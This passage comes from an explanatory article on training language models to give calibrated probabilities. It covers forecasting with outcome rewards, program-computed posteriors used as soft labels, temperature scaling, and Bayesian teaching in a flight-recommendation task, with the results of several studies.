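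They tested this on DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can be acceptable. An ordinary RLVR model, when asked three times, often repeated a diagnosis. Training the model to write a list instead raised the score for covering the acceptable diagnoses from 0.62 to 0.79, and the model used a little over half as many tokens to answer. When the model also gave a confidence for each diagnosis, the calibration error for the first one was only 0.01.

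However, the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 50% to 42% without confidences, and from 55% to 43% with them. That could make the answers worse for a user who reads only the first line, but the list is probably more useful to a doctor deciding which tests to order.

The confidences were too high on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. The right answer was among the model's three answers less than 30% of the time, so the three confidences should have added up to less than 0.3 on average. Instead, they tended to add up to 1, as though one of the three answers had to be right. The calibration error for the model's first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained with RLCR to give one answer. Probabilities must add up to 1 across all possible answers, but the model left no probability for answers outside its list. The reward penalizes this, so training could in principle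 have corrected it, but the model rarely produced confidences with a different sum.

### Rewards from real events

Forecasting needs no extra reward term for correctness. The question fixes the event, so the model can't score well by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and assigning it a probability near zero. Squared error alone is therefore a safe reward.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, along with news headlines from before each prediction date. They started with 10,000 real questions and later added 100,000 generated ones. The table gives results on 1,265 new questions. Each of the trained model's forecasts combines seven attempts.

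| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The small model overtook o1, then a leading reasoning model, but stayed well behind the market.

Results like these mean little if the model has seen the answers, and leaks can be subtle. If someone collects questions of the form "Will X happen by December?" in June, the ones that have already been settled are mostly those where X happened. Turtel and colleagues took several precautions:

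- Every prediction date in the test came after the last training question had been settled.
- The test included only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, which removes the bias towards events that happened early.
- OpenAI's o3 checked the headlines for anything that nobody could have known on the prediction date, and the researchers dropped the affected questions.
- The model saw each training question only once, in chronological order, because a second pass would let it memorise the outcomes.

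They also encountered the problem with GRPO's division before Bereket and Leskovec explained it. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, only 7.9% were in those ranges, although some answers drifted into Chinese or gibberish until the researchers penalized this.

The "banana" problem returns when a question, such as who will win an election, comes without a list of possible answers. To deal with this, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared rewards on such questions and found that squared error plus a reward for accuracy worked better than squared error alone. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

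In all this work the evidence arrives ready-made. Two systems from October 2026 learn to search for it as well. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, forecast 1,028 events on several dates each, with access only to articles published by each date. All the events were settled after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised them. On new events its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. (Many of these questions have more than two possible outcomes, and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, so the model was only slightly better than that before training.)

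Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's shortfall into the loss from evidence it failed to find and the loss from misjudging the evidence it found. They had one version of the model forecast from evidence that another had gathered, and found that training reduced both losses. The second reduction is more relevant here because it reflects better induction, not just better searching. They also confirmed that GRPO's division makes the probabilities worse while hardly affecting how often the most likely outcome is right. With more than two outcomes, the division can flatten a distribution as well as sharpen it.

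The other system looks weaker than its headline result suggests. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter model trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions beat four leading companies' models. It scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, where lower is better. But a forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten them all. The questions were hard, since the researchers chose ones with uncertain market odds, but those odds still scored 0.189. Training did improve calibration, reducing the error from 0.185 to 0.128.

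To prevent leaks, they screened the search results with a list of banned websites, a date filter and a language model, but this could also keep the forecasting model from information it needed. In one published example, the question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The screening rejected the pages that the forecasting model tried to open, and the model reasoned as though the 2024 election were still to come. It gave a probability of 20%. No meeting took place, so the squared error was only 0.04, and an outcome reward would have reinforced that reasoning.

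*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaks altogether by training a model to forecast events that haven't happened yet and rewarding it once they are settled. The model's forecasts improved over eight days of training. This method only works for questions that settle within days, and it can't show whether the training improves forecasts of slower events.

Good evidence may also matter more than the training. Afifi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Jeen and colleagues in which the same kind of training improved a model by 7 points when it had research to read and by 3 points when it didn't. We should expect a gain closer to 3 points than to 7 for the tennis club's newest member, because there is nothing to read about them.

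### One probability or a whole distribution

Scoring a model's confidence in one answer doesn't train how it divides the remaining probability among other answers. Suppose two models both diagnose appendicitis in the same patient with a confidence of 0.4. The first gives the other 0.6 to a kidney stone, and the second spreads it over twenty rare conditions. These beliefs call for different tests, but RLCR gives both models the same reward. Scoring a list of answers with probabilities partly fixes this, but only when there are few enough possibilities to list. Damani and colleagues note that enumerating and scoring every possible answer is usually impractical.

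For a yes-or-no event, a single probability describes the whole forecast. If a model gives a 70% chance that the newcomer will win on Saturday, the other 30% must belong to a loss. This is why scoring stated probabilities suits forecasting so well.

But even a perfect forecast of Saturday's match doesn't give the full posterior for *p*, the newcomer's chance of winning any match. The newcomer has three wins and a loss, while a regular member has 39 wins and 19 losses. Under a uniform prior, both have a 0.67 chance of winning their next match, so a model earns the same reward for saying 0.67 in either case. If both then lose, the estimate for the newcomer should fall to 0.57, but the estimate for the regular member should fall only to 0.66.

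A developer could score that difference indirectly by asking for a new forecast after each result, much as AlphaBet revisits its events. Scoring the model's whole distribution for *p* directly would require comparing it with either the true value of *p* or a posterior, and the club's records contain neither.

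## Can computed posteriors replace the missing labels?

The tennis club's records contain no posterior for *p*, but a developer who invents a club can compute one. The developer decides how ability varies among the members and how it affects their matches, so Bayes' rule gives a definite posterior for any set of results. Zhang and colleagues do this thousands of times in program-based posterior training. A language model invents each situation and writes a program that computes the posterior, which is then used as the label.

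### From a story to a posterior

The method extends a system for imitating human reasoning. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggest that people facing a new situation put together a small mental model of whatever seems relevant, and then reason within it. Their Model Synthesis Architecture does this with a language model and a probabilistic program, which describes how chance produces the data in a form that lets a computer reason backwards from data to causes. Given the story of our tennis newcomer, it would work roughly like this:

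1. The language model translates the facts (three wins and a loss) and the question (how likely is a win?) into code.
2. It adds background knowledge that the story leaves out, such as how much ability varies between players.
3. It lists which quantities depend on which. A result might depend on ability, which stays the same, and on effort, which changes from match to match.
4. It writes the full program, including a prior for each unknown quantity.
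5. A computer runs the program to find the posterior.

Wong and colleagues use rejection sampling for the last step. With a uniform prior, the computer picks a value of *p* at random, simulates four matches with it, and keeps the value only if the newcomer wins exactly three. It keeps about one value in five, and the kept values follow the Beta(4, 2) curve.

Wong and colleagues tested whether such programs reason as people do. Participants read short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons, judged how strong the athletes were, and predicted the results of new contests. Some stories included details that other participants had made up, such as injuries. The programs' posteriors were closer to people's judgments than the answers the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave without a program. The posteriors matched people's judgments about as well as the judgments of one half of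 the participants matched those of the other half.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar procedure to make training data, and have a language model write the stories too. Their dataset has 14,912 scenarios and 59,633 questions, split about equally between sports, healthcare and other subjects. In one scenario, teams of five watchmakers race to assemble watches, and Felix loses three times with three different sets of teammates. The program estimates Felix's dexterity at 34 on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimate is cautious but sensible, because a team's defeat is weak evidence about any one member.

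### Keeping the whole distribution

A developer could use the posterior's mean as the label, or keep the posterior's shape by dividing the range of possible answers into bins and recording the probability in each. The table shows the binned posteriors for the tennis newcomer and for the regular member with 39 wins and 19 losses, using five bins and a uniform prior.

| Chance of winning a match | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
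|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label, newcomer | 0.7% | 8.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 26.3% |
| Soft label, regular member | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.7% | 85.4% | 0.9% |
| Point label, either player | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Both players have a mean of 0.67, so a point label can't distinguish them, but the soft labels show that we know much more about the regular member.

During training, the model's loss (its penalty) on each question is

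loss = −Σ *pₖ* log *p̂ₖ*

where *pₖ* is the program's probability for bin *k* and *p̂ₖ* is the model's. The actual training uses much finer bins than the table, each corresponding to a whole number on a scale from 0 to 100. Those numbers are tokens that the model can output, so *p̂ₖ* is just the probability the model gives to that token.

With the newcomer's five bins and natural logarithms, three possible beliefs have these losses:

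| Model's belief | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the point label |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the posterior | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| 20% in every bin | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 90% in the 0.6–0.8 bin, 2.5% in each other bin | 2.25 | 0.11 |

With the soft label, matching the posterior gives the lowest possible loss, and the overconfident belief has a higher loss than complete ignorance. The overconfident belief scores best with the point label, even though the mean is a good summary of the posterior.

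### What the training changed

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B. They kept some patterns of evidence out of the training data to stop the models from succeeding by memorising a template. One such pattern might be that a player wins every match but one, always with the same teammates.

On sports scenarios with unfamiliar patterns, the trained Llama came closer to the programs' posteriors than the original did. The original tended to concentrate its probability on multiples of ten, while the trained version produced smoother distributions. The researchers also edited one scenario in steps, flipping a result or swapping two players each time to make a player called Jamal look stronger. Both models raised their estimates of Jamal's strength, but the original's estimates levelled off sooner. A copy of Llama trained only on sports scenarios also improved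 on healthcare scenarios.

These tests use the programs' own answers as the standard, so comparisons with people are more informative. The original Llama had an R-squared of 0.509 with human judgments, so its answers accounted for about half of the variation in people's average answers. Training raised this to 0.775, about the same as the 0.769 for programs that the Model Synthesis Architecture wrote for each story. The trained model doesn't need to write or run a program to produce its answers.

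Some of the benefit carried over to outside benchmarks. On OpenEstimate, which tests estimates of obscure statistics, Llama's average error fell from 29.0 to 23.3. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, its calibration error fell from 0.281 to 0.112, while its accuracy barely changed, rising from 60.0% to 61.2%. The training therefore mostly affected the model's confidence in its MMLU answers, as labels for uncertainty should. But MMLU questions have known answers, and lower confidence in them doesn't show that the model weighs evidence well.

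### Cheaper ways to lower confidence

Temperature scaling is a standard way to correct overconfidence without retraining. It divides the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities by a constant, the temperature. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a 95% probability, or odds of 19 to 1. A temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, 4.4 to 1, so the probability falls to 81%. The ranking of the answers stays the same. To choose the temperature, the developer needs some questions with known answers. Zhang and colleagues chose a temperature for each dataset.

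The table compares the calibration error of several versions of Llama. HellaSwag asks which sentence best continues a description of an everyday scene.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | MMLU | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.281 | 0.462 | 0.196 |
| Original, asked to state its confidence | 0.084 | 0.470 | 0.141 |
| Original, temperature scaling | 0.100 | 0.245 | 0.023 |
| Trained on posterior means | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.060 |
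| Trained on full posteriors | 0.112 | 0.275 | 0.064 |
| Trained on full posteriors, temperature scaling | 0.069 | 0.223 | 0.032 |
| Trained on simulated draws | 0.043 | 0.105 | 0.222 |

On all three benchmarks, temperature scaling alone reduced the original model's error by more than training on full posteriors did, so uniformly lowering confidence can achieve much of the improvement. Asking the original model for its confidence also worked well on MMLU, though its accuracy dropped from 60.0% to 42.8% when it answered in that format.

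Training still seems to improve on temperature scaling alone. With temperature scaling applied to both, the trained model was better calibrated than the original on MMLU and TruthfulQA, but slightly worse on HellaSwag. It also gave more probability to the correct answers on all three. A developer can also use the trained model on a new subject without first collecting correct answers to set the temperature.

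Full posteriors were usually better labels than means, as we would expect from the losses above. Training on means still reduced the calibration error, which is more surprising because a point label rewards certainty. One reason may be that a small model can't calculate the mean exactly. If it often misses by a few points, it does best to spread its probability over nearby numbers, which may make it less confident elsewhere too.

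The "simulated draws" come from running a program forwards, which Zhang and colleagues call forward sampling. For our tennis club, the computer would pick a value of *p*, simulate four matches and record the results with *p* as the label. One newcomer with three wins and a loss might get the label 0.81 and another 0.55, but over many simulated players with that record, the labels would follow Beta(4, 2). These labels are as noisy as real outcomes, but they can be generated immediately and in any quantity. Because the computer doesn't have to compute each posterior, the researchers could produce hundreds of times more examples.

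Judging by MMLU and TruthfulQA, training on enough simulated draws can make up for the noise in them. But on HellaSwag the model trained on simulated draws was worse calibrated than the original, and its OpenEstimate error only fell to 27.7, compared with 23.3 for the model trained on full posteriors.

### Whose posterior is it?

A computed posterior is correct only under the assumptions of the program that produced it, and here a language model wrote the program. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates were further from the computed posteriors than the original Llama's, and concluded that even strong models have trouble with these problems. But Gemini's estimates may have been based on different assumptions. For our newcomer, a program that starts from a uniform prior gives 67 out of 100. A model using a prior in which the members are closely matched would give 54, which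 would be counted as 13 points off even though the calculation was correct.

Uninformative answers can also score well by this measure. Suppose the posterior means for two players are 30 and 70. A model that answers 50 for both is off by 20 on average, while one that answers 5 and 95 ranks the players correctly but is off by 25. Zhang and colleagues scored Llama on the average of all its possible answers, weighted by probability, which tends to fall near the middle when the model is very uncertain. Gemini's score also improved when they averaged 100 of its answers.

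For the same reason, we should be careful with the copy of Llama trained on Gemini's answers. Using the programs as the standard favours a model that learned from them.

Some of the published labels look wrong. In a scenario about pickleball, Tariq and Leo win two doubles matches, then narrowly lose a third to Sarah and Maya when they are tired and the wind is strong. One question asks for the probability that they would comfortably win a rematch the next morning in calm, cool conditions. The program's answer is 0. Other scenarios use a scale on which 0 means that the first team is sure to win, and the program may have used that scale here by mistake. But a certain win would be just as hard to justify. Another label, in a healthcare scenario, gives a high value for how much a patient called Gina had been fasting during a test in which Gina's group did well. That value would make sense if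 fasting helps or was common that day, but the story implies neither.

These few examples don't show how common such labels are. Zhang and colleagues compared their programs with ones from Wong and colleagues' Model Synthesis Architecture on the same scenarios, and the answers agreed closely. But both sets of programs were written with similar prompts, so they could share the same bad assumptions. The architecture doesn't catch these, because it accepts the first program that runs. The comparison with human judgments is better evidence that the programs are reasonable, but it covers only sports.

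One remedy is to average over many programs instead of relying on one. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) has a language model write many programs for the same problem, finds a posterior for each, and takes a weighted average. Suppose half of the programs for our newcomer use the uniform prior and half use Beta(10, 10). The chance of exactly three wins in four matches is 20% under the first prior and 25% under the second, so Bayes' rule gives the second slightly more weight, and the combined estimate is 0.60. This represents disagreement about the prior more fairly than 0.67 or 0.54, the estimates from each prior alone. Averaging doesn't help with an assumption that every program shares, such as that the newcomer reported every loss.

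The experiment also doesn't test the main hypothesis about RLVR. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their method with RLVR or apply it to a model trained with RLVR. Both models they used date from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model. The models had to answer with a number or a choice from a list, and in the invented scenarios they were told to give only the number, with no working. A current reasoning model might already do well on these questions, or it might write the probabilistic program itself, as Gemini did in the protein worlds once it could run code.

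### When a guess teaches more than the truth

For many situations, nobody can write a good program. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can learn to update its beliefs in a simple setting and apply that skill in messier ones.

The simple setting is booking flights. A simulated user has a fixed preference about each of four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each preference is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 means a strong preference for low values and 1 means a strong preference for high ones. That allows 5⁴ − 1 = 624 users, excluding the one whose preferences are all 0. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then finds out which one the user chose.

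The Bayesian Assistant, an ideal reasoner, starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently and recommends the flight that best fits the average preferences of those who remain. Its recommendations were right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. After five rounds, people scored 47% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51%, while three small open models scored 37% or 38%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

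Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the small models on 6,240 conversations, using two teachers. The "oracle" had access to the user's preferences and always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. The Bayesian Assistant had access only to the conversation so far, so it often recommended the wrong flight, especially in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. The training data covered only flights.

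| Model and training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B, oracle | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, oracle | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, oracle | 53% | 48% | 66% |
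| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Every model learned more from the guesses than from the right answers. Van Steenkiste and Linzen, two of the researchers, expected the guesses to teach a model to maintain uncertainty and update its beliefs (*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, 2026).

A simpler explanation is that the Bayesian Assistant's guesses are less noisy than the oracle's recommendations. Suppose that, given the conversation so far, flight A is the right choice with probability 0.7 and flight B with probability 0.3. The oracle recommends A in 70% of such conversations and B in the rest, and nothing in the text explains the difference. If the model sees five of these conversations, there is a 16% chance that the oracle recommends B in most of them, and the model may wrongly learn that the evidence favors B. The Bayesian Assistant recommends A every time, so a single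 conversation is enough to show which flight the evidence favors.

Two control experiments with Gemma fit this explanation. In the first, the oracle recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time, which made it wrong about as often as the Bayesian Assistant. The model trained on these recommendations was only 45% accurate after five rounds, so mistakes alone don't help; the Bayesian Assistant's do because they follow from the evidence. In the second, the Bayesian Assistant started from other priors. Even when its prior was designed to be the opposite of the language model's own assumptions about users, the trained model scored 66%, compared with 61% after training with the oracle. This suggests that a model can still learn how to update from labels based on a questionable prior, which is encouraging for program-based posterior training.

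However, the guess is A whether the evidence supports A with probability 0.51 or 0.99, just like the best answer under a right-or-wrong reward. With enough conversations, the oracle's recommendations would teach the model the 0.7 probability, because the oracle would recommend flight A 70% of the time. Soft labels have the advantages of both, since they contain the 0.7 and don't vary from one conversation to the next.

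Qiu and colleagues also trained Gemma on the Bayesian Assistant's best estimate of the user's preferences, without any recommendations. When they derived recommendations from this model's stated estimates, 79% were right, but the model's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training Gemma on both estimates and recommendations brought both figures close to 79%. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues trained a model to state better probabilities about the weather, its decisions barely improved.

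The transfer to web shopping is impressive because shoppers want things like a machine-washable shirt in a particular size, and nobody has a Bayesian model of such preferences. But in all three tasks, the model has to work out what someone likes from their choices. Transfer from less similar problems looks much weaker. After Zhang and colleagues trained their Llama on their own scenarios, its accuracy on questions from the flight task rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%.

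Real people were also harder to predict than simulated users. Qiu and colleagues had 500 people state their preferences and then choose flights, and the choices didn't always match the preferences. The original models did fairly well from the start, probably because most people like cheap flights, but they didn't improve over the rounds. The models with Bayesian training did, and they consistently beat the ones with oracle training, though only some of them beat the original models. They also coped better with inconsistent users than the Bayesian Assistant did. The Assistant rules out a set of preferences after one choice that contradicts it, so a single careless click can eliminate the right one.

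### Beliefs inside the trained models

A model could learn to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without forming anything like its beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs inside the same fine-tuned models, mainly Gemma.

After five rounds, the Bayesian-trained Gemma agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-trained one. Its errors were also more reasonable. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-trained model. Its uncertainty also followed the Assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30. The model therefore learned something about when to be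 unsure from guesses that didn't include probabilities. One possible reason is that when two flights are nearly tied, a small change in the evidence can reverse the guess, which makes it hard for the model to predict.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained probes to estimate the model's beliefs about the user's preferences from its internal activity. In both trained models, the probes recovered beliefs similar to the Bayesian Assistant's from about the middle layers onwards. Before the final round, their divergence from the Assistant's beliefs was 0.25 after Bayesian training and 0.40 after oracle training, where zero would be a perfect match. In the original Gemma, the probes did no better than assuming that every preference was equally likely.

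To test whether the models used these beliefs well, the researchers put the decoded beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. If the resulting recommendations are much better than the model's own, the model has information it isn't using. The table shows how often each set of recommendations agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's.

| Model and training | Model's own recommendation | Decoded beliefs plus formula |
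|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Bayesian | 84% | 86% |
| Gemma, oracle | 69% | 78% |
| Llama, Bayesian | 83% | 86% |
| Llama, oracle | 72% | 82% |
| Qwen, Bayesian | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen, oracle | 68% | 74% |

For Gemma, the formula adds only 2 points after Bayesian training but 9 after oracle training. The oracle-trained model evidently represents more about the user than it uses in its recommendations. The formula narrows the gap between the two versions from 15 points to 8, so roughly half of the advantage of Bayesian training seems to come from better beliefs and half from better use of them. This division is rough because a probe may miss some of what the model represents.

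A probe can also find information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore altered Gemma's internal activity to resemble its activity in conversations where the user had a different preference, such as for short flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed in the same cases as the Bayesian Assistant's would. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained one 0.52, on a measure where a model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5. When the researchers inserted activity from the Bayesian-trained model into the oracle-trained one, the score rose to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore helped the oracle-trained model, but it still didn't use them as well as the Bayesian-trained model did.

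Results from the three model families point to different reasons why guesses are the better labels. Llama's two versions differ mainly in how well they use their beliefs, since the formula cuts the gap between them from 11 points to 4. For Qwen, the formula doesn't narrow the gap, which suggests that Bayesian training improved its beliefs but not its use of them. Altering Qwen's internal beliefs also had almost no effect on its recommendations, but the researchers had chosen the settings for that test using Gemma.
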